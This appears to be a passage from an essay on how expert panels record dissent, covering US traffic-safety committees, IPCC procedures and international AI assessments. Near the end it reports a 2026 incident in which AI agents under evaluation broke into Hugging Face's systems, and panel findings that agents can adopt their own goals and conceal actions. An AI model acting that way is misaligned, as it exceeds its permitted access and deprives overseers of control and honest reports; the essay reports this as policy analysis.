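Everyone agreed that when two cars collide head-on, each car's change in speed is inversely proportional to its weight, and that the risk of death rises with roughly the fourth power of that change. If one car weighs twice as much as the other, the people in the lighter car are therefore about 2⁴, or 16, times as likely to die as those in the heavier one.

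Greene and Keller argued that the outcome of a collision depends on the ratio of the vehicles' weights, so if every car became 10% lighter, the changes in speed would stay the same. They tested this with estimates from Charles Kahane, an analyst at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose 1997 study the majority had also relied on. According to his figures, cutting the weight of all cars and light trucks by 10% would add about 16 deaths a year in crashes with other road users, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero.

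The same figures gave about 830 more deaths a year in single-vehicle crashes. The dissenters published this result even though it was awkward for them. They called it suspect, "though not necessarily wrong", because heavier cars did no better than lighter ones when the government crashed them into a fixed barrier. The majority's chapter contains a possible answer, although it isn't presented as one. Many of the things that cars hit, such as trees and guard rails, bend or move, and they give way more when the car is heavier, so the people inside slow down less abruptly.

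The majority mentioned the dissent in two sentences of its chapter and defended its use of Kahane's work in a footnote. Greene and Keller had quoted a 1996 review of a draft of his study, which found that large uncertainties made it impossible to predict the effect of lighter cars with reasonable precision. The majority quoted the same review's advice to give policymakers "a sense of the range of uncertainty", and pointed out that the final version of the study had done this.

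Both quotations were fair. Together they show that the two sides largely agreed about how uncertain the estimate was but disagreed about whether a committee should publish such an uncertain estimate. They also agreed that manufacturers could save a lot of fuel with better engines and transmissions, without making cars lighter. The majority's chapter cites Greene's work for the method it used to calculate how much fuel saving would be worth the cost.

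The argument continued outside the committee, and some of it was about the dissenters. In *Does CAFE Kill?*, Leonard Evans called Greene "an environmental zealot" and Keller an automotive journalist. The National Research Council listed Greene as working at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Keller as retired from priceline.com. Evans, a traffic safety researcher, added that he was a member of the National Academies and that the committee's only two Academies members had sided with the majority. His more relevant objection was to the reasoning of Greene and Keller, who had taken several of their basic facts about weight and safety from a book he wrote.

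Later research suggested that the majority had some reason to worry about the lightest cars, but that Greene and Keller were right that a general rule about weight was too simple. In 1997 Kahane couldn't separate the effect of a car's weight from the effect of its size, a limitation the dissenters had stressed. He could in a 2012 study of newer vehicles, and he estimated that taking 100 pounds out of a lighter car without shrinking it raised the death rate by about 1.6%. For heavier cars and for light trucks, the effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

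### Written rules in Britain and the European Union

Under the UK government's Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees, the chair should make sure that members fully discuss any significant difference of opinion. If they still can't resolve it, the committee's report should reflect it accurately. A committee can do this by describing both views without naming anyone, so the code doesn't guarantee that dissenting members can sign their views.

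The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food for the European Union. Regulation 178/2002 lets its scientific panels decide by majority but requires them to record minority opinions. EFSA must include those minority opinions whenever it publishes a panel's opinion.

One such opinion concerned bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics. In 2010 an EFSA panel kept the existing limit on how much people could safely consume each day. One member agreed that recent studies were not good enough to justify a lower figure, but thought they raised enough doubt that the panel should call the limit temporary. EFSA set a lower, temporary limit in 2015 and replaced it in 2023 with one 20,000 times lower. These changes supported the member's view that the panel should have been less confident in the limit, though the member had not predicted a particular number.

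### Which disputes end in a signed dissent?

Radford, Rossi, Greene and Keller objected to how far the majority had gone beyond data that everyone considered incomplete. Schachman and Yamamoto objected mainly to a definition and to the report's priorities. None of these dissenters accused colleagues of errors in reading instruments or in arithmetic, which a committee can usually correct before it publishes. In each case, members could study the same material for months and still reasonably disagree.

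They also expected the text to affect policy. The committee no longer preferred the linear estimates, but Rossi still objected to them because he thought cautious regulators would use the highest published number. A disagreement of the same size might not have seemed worth an appendix in an academic review.

These are only the published disputes, however. The Academies keep deliberations confidential, so outsiders cannot compare these disputes with similar ones that members settled by softening a sentence.

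A printed reply helps most when it addresses the dissenter's argument rather than just restating the majority's conclusion. The majority's footnote on car safety did this, and it narrowed a broad disagreement about safety to a question about when to publish an uncertain estimate. But the footnote was hard to find because it was in small print in chapter 4, some 45 pages before the dissent it answered. The Academies' rules from around 2005 required the introduction to direct readers to a dissent, but they didn't require the majority to print a reply beside it.

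## Why does the IPCC report disagreement without naming anyone?

IPCC authors who disagree about the science have no right to include a signed dissent in a report, like the one Radford and Rossi wrote for the National Academies. But the IPCC sometimes names a government that objects to a sentence. Scientists and governments have different jobs in an IPCC report, and much of the case for a single text without names concerns the governments rather than the scientists.

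### Scientists write the chapters and governments approve the summary

IPCC authors are volunteers who assess published research. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Each group writes a long report and a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. Outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the last, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Delegates from the IPCC's 195 member governments can then attend a meeting that approves the summary line by line. They accept the long report as a whole.

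Scientists mostly argue while they write the chapters. In *Aspiring to consensus*, a talk he gave as the IPCC's chair, Skea (2025) quotes the rules for this stage. Authors should identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, and give the arguments for them. They must also record valid views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view". An author who loses an argument can therefore ask her colleagues to describe her position in the chapter, without her name. But the colleagues who disagree with her also help judge whether her view is scientifically valid, and so whether the chapter includes it.

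Objections from outside reviewers are easier to trace. Once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, and in recent assessments it has usually named the reviewers. The 2021 report on the physical science received more than 78,000 comments. A patient reader can look up who objected to a sentence and how the authors answered, which is impossible with a National Academies report. But the published files don't include the authors' discussions with one another.

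### When governments can't agree

Under Principle 10 of the *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013), governments must do their best to reach consensus when approving a report. If they can't, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Disagreements about scientific, technical or socio-economic matters go in the document itself, and those about policy or procedure go in the report of the meeting.

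Skea gives several examples of governments using this rule. In 2007 the group on limiting climate change wrote that nuclear power, which supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2005, could supply 18% in 2030 if carbon prices reached up to $50 a tonne. A footnote reads, "Austria could not agree with this statement," but doesn't give Austria's reasons. Tuvalu objected in the same summary to a reference to the "low costs" of forest projects. Its footnote quotes a page of the underlying report, which says that costs rise significantly once you count what else the land could be used for, so a reader can check the objection in a few minutes.

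In 2018 two governments attached longer statements to their acceptance of the special report on 1.5°C of warming. Saudi Arabia complained that the report discussed national climate pledges after governments had agreed to leave them out, and it listed the sections it wanted removed. The United States stated that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. It also objected that parts of the report had changed substantially after the second draft, sometimes using new literature. Neither government explained in its statement why any particular scientific result was wrong.

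All of Skea's examples of recorded dissent come from governments. They don't identify a person, so they aren't named dissents as defined earlier. Readers also can't tell from them whether any scientist shared the objection.

Governments also settle arguments by adding definitions in footnotes, some of which Skea lists. One defines "unabated" fossil fuels as those used without substantially reducing emissions, for example by capturing at least 90% of a power plant's carbon dioxide. Another describes the term "nature-based solutions" as "the subject of ongoing debate" because of concerns that people might think such measures could solve climate change on their own. It doesn't identify who has those concerns. Delegates who were in the room will know what the argument was about, but most other readers will see only a definition.

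### How "medium confidence" replaces a list of names

Authors rely heavily on calibrated language to report disagreements about the science. The IPCC's 2010 guidance, which they still used for the assessment completed in 2023, is to rate each important finding in two ways. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a nine-box grid, and the table describes its corners.

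| | Limited evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | A few studies point the same way | Many good studies point the same way, so confidence is highest |
| Low agreement | A few studies conflict, so confidence is lowest | Many good studies exist, but researchers draw different conclusions |

Authors can combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The guidance allows them some discretion, so the same pair of ratings doesn't always lead to the same level. If they can estimate a probability, they may also use a separate scale, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

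Skea's talk includes a typical finding from the 2022 report on limiting climate change. The report states that progress in aligning financial flows with the goals of the Paris Agreement "remains slow", and that climate finance is unevenly distributed across regions and sectors. It gives the whole sentence "high confidence".

This finding probably belongs near the top right of the grid, but a reader can't tell from the label exactly which box it falls in. The evidence might be robust and the agreement only medium, or the other way round. The sentence also contains two claims. Researchers can measure how unevenly money is distributed if someone has tracked it, but whether progress is "slow" depends partly on how fast one thinks it should be. An economist might accept the first claim and dispute the second, and the label would look the same.

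More information is lost with "medium confidence", which can describe either a few studies that agree or many that conflict. A government might pay for more studies if there are only a few, but if good studies conflict, it would do better to ask why, since another study of the same kind may just add to one side. Authors can avoid this problem by printing the ratings for both evidence and agreement, such as "medium evidence, high agreement", but they often print only the confidence level.

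In the rules that Skea quotes, "agreement" means agreement in the scientific literature, though it is easily misread as the share of authors who voted for a finding. An author team could be evenly split about a question on which most published papers agree. Readers therefore can't tell from the label how many authors had doubts, who they were, or what bothered them. The chapters usually give some of the reasons, with references to the papers on each side, but few ministers will read that far.

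The language can be hard to follow even without names. Skea's example of its "over-enthusiastic" use comes from the 2014 synthesis report, which discussed emission paths that were "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C.

### The ice that was missing from the 2007 sea-level range

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise global sea level by several metres. Much of it rests on rock below sea level, which leaves it exposed to warm ocean water. In 2001 the IPCC reported wide agreement that the ice sheet was very unlikely to cause a substantial rise in sea level before 2100.

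That agreement didn't last. In 2002 Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Satellites also showed glaciers accelerating in Greenland and West Antarctica. The ice-sheet models of the time couldn't reproduce this, so the IPCC had good reason to distrust them when it wrote its 2007 report, but nobody had published a better model.

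The main projections therefore leave out any further acceleration. The table compares them with the previous projections and a more recent set.

| IPCC report | Period | Projected rise in sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, all scenarios | 1990 to 2100 | 0.09–0.88 metres |
| 2007, all scenarios | 1980–1999 to 2090–2099 | 0.18–0.59 metres, excluding "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow" |
| 2021, highest-emissions scenario | 1995–2014 to 2100 | 0.63–1.01 metres (likely range) |

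The 2007 range did allow for ice flowing into the sea at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003. The report calculated that if this flow increased in proportion to global temperature, the top of the range would rise by another 0.1 to 0.2 metres, to between 0.7 and 0.8 metres. It said that larger values couldn't be ruled out, but that the ice was too poorly understood to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

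Someone who compared only the main figures would have thought that the worst case had improved by almost 30 centimetres since 2001. The IPCC warned against this in a footnote, explaining that the 2001 report would have given a similar range if it had treated uncertainties in the same way. So the IPCC disclosed both the omission and the reason for it. But the summary did not show how worried the ice experts were or how far apart their estimates might be.

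For *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved in the 2007 assessment. They concluded that its authors made no prediction for West Antarctica partly because of new observations, and partly because of whom the IPCC had chosen for the writing groups and how those people worked together. Readers of the 2007 summary couldn't have known this, and would reasonably have assumed that the number was missing only because of the state of the science.

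In 2021 the IPCC handled the same problem differently. Besides giving the likely range in the table, it wrote that it couldn't rule out a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 with very high emissions, and gave this "low confidence". The figure drew partly on a survey of ice experts and partly on a disputed theory about how tall ice cliffs collapse. This was much more useful to someone designing a flood barrier than a warning with no number. Readers may take "low confidence" to mean "low probability", when it means that the IPCC doesn't have a firm basis for the estimate.

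The IPCC made this improvement without naming any dissenters. In 2007, people mainly lacked a number for the more extreme possibility and a rough description of who took it seriously, such as "some ice-sheet modellers".

### Critics of consensus

*The Limits of Consensus* (2007) used the ice sheet as a central example. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist who had written for the IPCC, wrote it with Brian O'Neill and two other researchers. They accepted that consensus had helped persuade governments that climate change was real, but argued that once governments believed this, they also needed to know about extreme outcomes that a consensus might leave out. The researchers worried that policymakers would remember a printed range and forget its caveats. They wanted the IPCC to make more use of evidence from outside computer models, such as past climates and surveys of experts, and to publish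 the range of views among its experts, including their disagreements. The IPCC could do this without attaching a name to each view.

Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues (2019) extended the argument in *Discerning Experts*, a book about how scientists assessed acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that assessors often felt pressure to present a single view, partly because they feared that politicians would use any open disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. In a *Scientific American* article about the book, three of its authors explain how this can lead a group to understate a risk. Suppose most scientists think a quantity is between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone can agree on 1 to 10, so the group reports that range as the consensus and leaves out the higher estimate.

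This is a convincing account of how the top of a range can get lost, but it doesn't show that consensus always makes a report too mild. If the few dissenters had thought the answer might be 0.01, the same process would have removed the reassuring possibility. Another part of the 2007 assessment contained a famous error that overstated the danger, a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

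After the press discovered that error, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council found in its 2010 report that reviewers had questioned the passage about the glaciers before publication and that the authors hadn't dealt with their comments adequately. The disagreement was on file, but someone who read only the chapter would not have known that anyone doubted the date.

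The Council recommended that lead authors document that they had considered a range of scientific viewpoints. It also wanted senior authors and review editors, who check how authors respond to comments, to ensure that properly documented alternative views got a fair hearing, but it didn't propose signed minority reports. It criticised some authors for expressing high confidence in statements with little evidence, and asked all three working groups to use a scale of evidence and agreement. According to a chronology the IPCC (2026) prepared for its members, the review led to changes in how authors prepare reports, describe uncertainty and correct errors.

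### The defence of a single text

The main advantage of line-by-line approval is that governments can't easily disown the summary. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter in *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, describes a general expectation that governments can't approve a statement and then question it in other international forums, especially the UN climate negotiations. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit the procedure with securing political support from all member governments, and note that IPCC assessments provided the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement.

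Delegates act as though the wording will matter later. Third World Network, a research and advocacy group that follows the negotiations, says delegates argued for more than seven hours over the phrase "principle of equity". Developing countries pointed out that the phrase was grounded in the underlying report. The United States refused to accept wording that other countries might present in the climate negotiations as endorsed by science.

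This also shows a drawback of getting governments to commit themselves. Velasco and colleagues warn that the procedure is slow and that governments may influence which points the summary emphasises or softens. John Houghton, a former leader of the IPCC's work on physical science, wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed the summaries "for political or ideological reasons". According to *Governmental Approval*, social scientists have increasingly disputed such claims. The argument about equity is hard to see as purely scientific.

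Approval also binds governments only loosely. In October 2018, the United States explicitly declined to endorse the findings of the 1.5°C report. At the UN climate conference that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in opposing a proposal to "welcome" the report. The conference instead welcomed the report's "timely completion".

Another argument for leaving out names is that opponents of climate policy would use them. A list of dissenting IPCC authors would be easy to quote on television, and viewers might not learn that one author objected to a minor point about rainfall while another rejected a central finding. The fear is reasonable, given that Republican staff on the US Senate's environment committee published a list in December 2007 of more than 400 "prominent scientists" who they said had disputed claims about man-made global warming that year.

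But they produced the list without the IPCC's help. By keeping its authors' disagreements anonymous, the IPCC can deny opponents those authors' names, which would be especially valuable to them, but they can still find other scientists. Anonymity may also make it harder for the public to tell a specialist's serious objection from a complaint by someone who has never worked on the subject. Neither the Senate list nor the IPCC's experience can show whether printed dissents would reduce trust in the reports.

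The argument about binding governments applies mainly to the summary. Governments don't approve the chapters sentence by sentence, so the IPCC could let scientists sign dissents in the chapters and still ask governments to agree on one summary. A delegate who disliked a finding might then quote the dissenting author to get it weakened in the summary. That would be a real drawback, though delegates can already quote published papers or reviewers' comments to do the same. This defence is weaker for the UN's new AI panel, which doesn't need governments to approve its findings.

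### Arguments over the rules in 2026

The IPCC is supposed to review its principles every five years. When it prepared for a review in early 2026, Şiir Kılkış, one of the scientists on its governing bureau, asked for a plan in case governments failed to reach consensus on a report. She called the lack of one "a void in the principles and procedures".

Principle 10 doesn't clearly state whether a report goes ahead if a government objects. Austria and Tuvalu allowed the 2007 summary to be approved with footnotes. If a government refused to do that, the others might disagree about whether they could approve the text over its objection.

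The IPCC (2026) published members' proposals for the review that March. India wrote that without consensus "there can be no approval and no report". Saudi Arabia saw no gap in the rules and wanted governments to keep talking or postpone the decision. On both countries' interpretation, one government could block a report, and recording an objection would be an option only for a government willing to let the text through. The United Kingdom proposed formal arrangements for voting when consensus fails, but only on procedural questions. At the March session, the governments postponed the review to future sessions and left Principle 10 unchanged.

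Governments have had trouble agreeing even on when the next assessment should come out. Some want all three main reports in 2028, in time for the next official review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others want to spread them over 2028 and 2029 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to settle the timeline. At a resumed session in December, they agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the timeline decision again (Carbon Brief, 2026, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*).

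At the March session, countries also argued about whether meeting reports should name them. The draft reports of three earlier meetings didn't identify who had said what. Germany, France and Panama wanted the reports to name countries, and Panama also wanted them to give the number of speakers on each side. Saudi Arabia opposed giving numbers and suggested identifying each speaker only as being from a developed or a developing country. India argued that because the IPCC works by consensus, it doesn't matter how many countries support a position. Belgium replied that the aim was to make the record more transparent, not to abandon consensus.

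Under Principle 10, the IPCC should record disagreements about policy and procedure in these meeting reports, so omitting names could make that part of the rule much less useful. The governments couldn't agree and deferred all three reports. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent reporting service, had meanwhile published its own account of the argument, with every country's name in capital letters.

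## How do international AI assessments treat disagreement now?

Governments can draw on two international assessments of AI: the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the work of the UN's scientific panel, which he co-chairs. Unlike an IPCC summary, neither needs line-by-line approval from governments. The Safety Report's procedures allowed some contributors to publish a named dissent, and one did so in 2024. The UN panel published its first report in July 2026 without explaining what happens when its members disagree.

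### Who can dissent from the Safety Report

The UK government's 2024 procedures require the Safety Report's writers to explain where and why the wider expert community disagrees. Explaining why is harder than reporting that experts disagree about a risk, which can take one sentence. But a minister may need to know whether they disagree about what the technology can do or about how companies will use it.

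Among the report's own contributors, Bengio has the final say on its scope, its writers and its wording. The Expert Advisory Panel meets at least twice to comment on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus, and if they fail, he decides. Members who still disagree may add a note stating their differing view.

The table shows who gets this option.

| Group | Who chooses them | Their job | Can they add a differing-view note? |
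|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | UK government | Decides what the report says | Has the final say anyway |
| Writers | The Chair | Draft the text | Not offered |
| Senior advisers | The Chair | Advise and support the writers | Not offered |
| Expert Advisory Panel | National governments and international organisations | Comment on drafts | Yes |

The note probably substitutes for a veto. Bengio can pick writers and advisers he expects to work well with, but he has to accept the panel members governments send, and he can overrule them. With it, a member who loses an argument can at least show her government that she raised it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list, panel members also share and promote the findings in their own countries, which would be awkward for someone who had lost an important argument and had no way to say so.

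The arrangement leaves out most of the famous researchers. Many panel members work for ministries or government agencies, while the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The advisers don't all agree. Hinton has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, have argued that people should think of AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Hinton, Narayanan and Kapoor are all listed as contributors, but under the procedures none of them can mark the passages they reject.

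Researchers who don't contribute to the report have even less opportunity to express disagreement in it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity's existence. He isn't among the writers or senior advisers of any edition, so his views can get into the report only if a writer cites them.

### Ciarán Seoighe's two notes

Seoighe's entry in the interim report of May 2024 consists of two separate notes, both on page 86.

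First, he complains that the general tone is "excessively negative". He accepts that the report describes the future of AI as undecided, but he worries that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone does, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report.

In the second note, Seoighe listed requests for future editions. He wanted them to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the places people get their information, and to cover regulations that could reduce these risks. He also wanted them to cover the use of human rights assessments before companies develop and deploy AI systems, and considered the lack of material on such assessments "a significant omission".

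The notes are short and written in the third person, like minutes ("Noted concern that..."). The first note doesn't quote any sentence that Seoighe found too negative, so a reader can't easily check the complaint. Tuvalu's footnote to the IPCC's 2007 summary was easier to check because it quoted the page that supported the objection.

Nobody replies to Seoighe in the report. In his own note, on the preceding two pages, Bengio writes that it was especially important to him to discuss AI's capabilities and risks "in a balanced way". He lists improvements he wants in the next edition, including more on AI's environmental impact and on the divide between countries that benefit from AI and those that don't, but he doesn't mention the tone. Readers therefore learn that the Chair aimed for balance and that one panel member thought he had missed it, but not how either would answer the other.

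It is hard to tell whether the notes had any effect. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warns in its key findings that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism", and stresses that people's decisions will determine what happens. This is close to what Seoighe wanted, but the report doesn't credit him and might have included it anyway. The 2026 edition partly went against his second note by narrowing its scope to risks from the most advanced AI and dropping the previous edition's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It left the wider social questions mostly to other assessments, including the UN panel's, but added a section on how AI affects people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

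### No page of differing views in 2025 or 2026

The 2025 edition has no "Differing views" section, even though 96 experts contributed to it and Seoighe was still on the panel. The option should have been available, because the 2024 procedures also covered this edition and, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, the report's developers followed them.

The missing section could mean that the panel's members were satisfied with the text, perhaps because they had more time to argue about it than they had for the interim report, which Bengio described as the product of "extremely rapid collaboration". Or members may have had objections but didn't think a note was worth the trouble. In 2024 the page of notes began with a statement that all the panel's members had been offered the chance to add one, so readers knew that the others had declined. Without such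 a page, readers have to know the procedures to realise that anyone could have dissented.

The contributors write near the front of the 2025 edition that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to reduce them. They don't list the questions or identify who holds which view.

Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second full edition, say more mildly that "contributors differ on some points". They say the Expert Advisory Panel provided "technical feedback only". The *Second Key Update* (2025), one of two short supplements that Bengio's team published between the full editions, uses the same phrase. The writers and the Chair considered comments from the panel, the senior advisers and outside reviewers, and used them "where appropriate". Their account of the process doesn't mention differing-view notes.

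It is unclear whether panel members still had a right to printed dissent, since the 2024 procedures covered only the first two publications. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, which hosts the procedures, still has a summary stating that the report can note dissenting views. The page was last changed in July 2025, during work on the second edition, and its update log mentions a new list of panel members but no new procedures. The old rules may have carried over informally, or the panel may have become a group of reviewers with no special right to object in print.

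The disclaimers have also changed slightly. The 2024 and 2025 reports carried a disclaimer that they did "not represent the views of the Chair" or of any particular contributor, which is odd if taken literally, because the Chair had the last word on every sentence. The 2026 wording, that the report does "not necessarily" represent their views, is more believable. Under either wording, the list of contributors doesn't show that Hinton or Narayanan endorses any particular finding.

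### How the reports describe the dispute over losing control

The Safety Report does more to describe disagreements in the wider field, as its procedures require. The clearest example is the disagreement about the risk that people could lose control of AI systems and have no clear way to regain it.

The 2025 edition's executive summary divides experts into three groups. Some consider a loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and some give it a modest chance but think it deserves attention because it would be so serious. In their section on the same risk, Clare and colleagues describe only two groups, experts who find such scenarios implausible and others who "view them as sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because of how severe they could be.

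The second description is less informative about what people believe. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could both be in the group that thinks the risk merits attention, although they would probably want very different policies. The 2025 version at least separated them. Neither passage gives the size of any group, so readers can't tell whether a handful or a majority of experts find the risk implausible.

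Clare and colleagues are better on the reasons. They trace the dispute to three questions:

- whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control
- whether they will tend to use those capabilities harmfully
- whether people will deploy them in places where they have the opportunity

They also give the sceptics' main arguments, that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. This helps readers see what evidence could change an expert's mind. For example, a well-monitored AI system that still hid a serious attack would weaken the second argument but might not affect the first.

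Clare and colleagues cite six sources for the view that an outcome as extreme as human extinction is plausible, and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible. The sources appear as numbers in the text, so readers have to look them up in a very long bibliography to find the names. Readers could also mistake six against four for a measure of expert opinion, when the counts reflect only which publications the writers chose to cite.

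The 2026 edition is more precise about the future of AI capabilities. It uses forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, and four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The scenarios run from stagnation to faster progress by 2030. Policymakers can see from this range how far apart the serious possibilities are, which is a large part of what the 2007 sea-level projections lacked. The range doesn't show which contributors expect which future.

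### The United States drops off the list

Saif Khan represented the US Department of Commerce on the advisory panel for the 2024 and 2025 reports. Clare and colleagues do not list the United States among the countries that nominated members for 2026. When the 2026 report came out, Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to support it after commenting on earlier versions.

The American government may have objected to the findings, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects in general. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The Department of Commerce didn't explain the decision when a reporter asked.

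A government's absence is a less informative form of disagreement than a differing-view note. When the United States refused to endorse the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, it attached a statement with at least some of its reasons. In 2026, a reader of the Safety Report would have to notice that the United States was missing from an alphabetical list, and even then wouldn't know whether any American official thought a particular claim was wrong. Many American researchers still worked on the report as writers and advisers, so the government's absence doesn't show what scientists in the United States think of it.

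### The UN panel has to write its own rules

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader scope, covering AI's benefits as well as its risks, and is supposed to publish a report every year. It says its mandate is to "document international scientific consensus and disagreements".

The UN General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly voted to appoint its 40 members to terms ending in February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The founding resolution doesn't settle whether the members themselves should vote on anything.

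In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the former negotiator Tony Oweke writes that a bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding how the UN's AI panel was run. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a meeting of all the member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. The UN's AI panel has no such meeting, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the rules themselves.

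This protects the panel from governments, but it also leaves the panel's leaders to decide what rights dissenters have. That needn't be a problem if the rules are public and were settled before any serious dispute. If the leaders write the rules during a dispute, a member on the losing side could reasonably suspect that the rules were designed to silence her.

The panel, whose members work mostly online, first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* soon after, on 1 July. According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point.

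The UN panel's disclaimer commits its members to more than the Safety Report's does. All 40 panel members have affirmed broad agreement with the findings, whereas contributors to the Safety Report can say that it doesn't necessarily reflect their views. But the UN disclaimer doesn't identify any point that a member rejected, or indicate how many members disagreed or how serious their disagreements were.

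Some readers assume that a panel's members all agree. Two weeks after the UN scientific panel's report came out, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised its definition of AI for leaving out the people who design and train the systems. He described the definition as "representing the consensus of 40 experts". He also pointed out that a later passage in the report traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, which fits poorly with that definition. Perhaps different members wrote the two passages and disagreed, or perhaps nobody noticed the mismatch. A short note on who had wanted another definition, or just on the alternatives the panel considered, would have settled this.

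The panel's first thematic brief, a shorter report on a single topic, came out in September 2026. It concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), attributes the conclusions to the panel as a whole, using the phrase "the Panel finds". One is that stopping this incident doesn't show people can reliably keep AI agents under control. Another is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The announcement quotes two members by name, Bengio and the AI engineering researcher Qinghua Lu, and both support the findings.

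The brief may well deserve its authority, since the incident was real and the panel distinguishes what it showed from what might happen with more capable agents. But only seven months earlier, the Safety Report described experts as deeply divided on the same question. Readers of the announcement can't tell whether the panel included any sceptics or, if it did, whether the incident persuaded them or they were outnumbered.

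### Criticism from Umeå

A week after the *Preliminary Report* came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the panel, which has a mandate to document disagreement, instead presented a "smoothed broad consensus". They write that disagreement is to be expected among forty experts from many disciplines and regions, and is "not a defect to be managed away".

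They slightly overstate the panel's admission by quoting the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The panel says only that no member is *expected* to, so all forty might endorse every point, though that seems unlikely.

The report's executive summary supports their main complaint. Over three pages, the panel describes gaps in the evidence and often uses "may", but it mentions no disagreement between experts. For example, it warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Clare and colleagues had reported in February that some experts find catastrophic loss of control implausible, and had given their reasons. Bengio led both projects, so he probably knew about the dispute. The panel may have left it out because it had only four months to produce a preliminary report on a much wider range of subjects.

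Tucker and colleagues also ask why the panel gives so much space to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risks, and less to the harm and inequality that existing systems cause. They note that these priorities match the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They object that the panel doesn't explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the priorities reflect careful judgment or just who was on the panel. They don't question the members' integrity. Seoighe's second note and the 1992 dissent on scientific misconduct were also largely about what a report should have covered. Readers can easily miss this kind of dispute in a consensus text because no sentence in it is false.

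They make five proposals. The panel could carry out the first three itself:

1. Publish a method for reaching conclusions, including how the panel handles minority positions and how much agreement counts as consensus.
2. Publish summaries of meetings, records of deliberation, and responses to experts' comments.
3. Where there is no consensus, present the competing scientific views with the basis for each, and use calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is.

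The other two need help from governments and UN staff. One is to publish each member's interests and have a standing committee manage conflicts of interest. The second is to pool the panel's funding and separate its scientific work from the UN office that runs its secretariat.

None of these proposals requires naming dissenters. The third would add detail to what the IPCC already does, giving the reasons on each side without names. The second might reveal names, depending on how the panel wrote its records, and IPCC governments have struggled to agree even on naming countries in meeting reports.

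Virginia Dignum, one of the five, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. That body's report carried much the same disclaimer.

Panel members must disclose their interests to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. These ties don't show that anyone's judgment was affected. But outsiders can't compare members' interests with their positions, as readers could after the FDA's 2005 painkiller vote, because they don't know which members argued for which findings.

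The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027. Oweke thinks the panel's decisions before then will determine whether governments come to rely on it.

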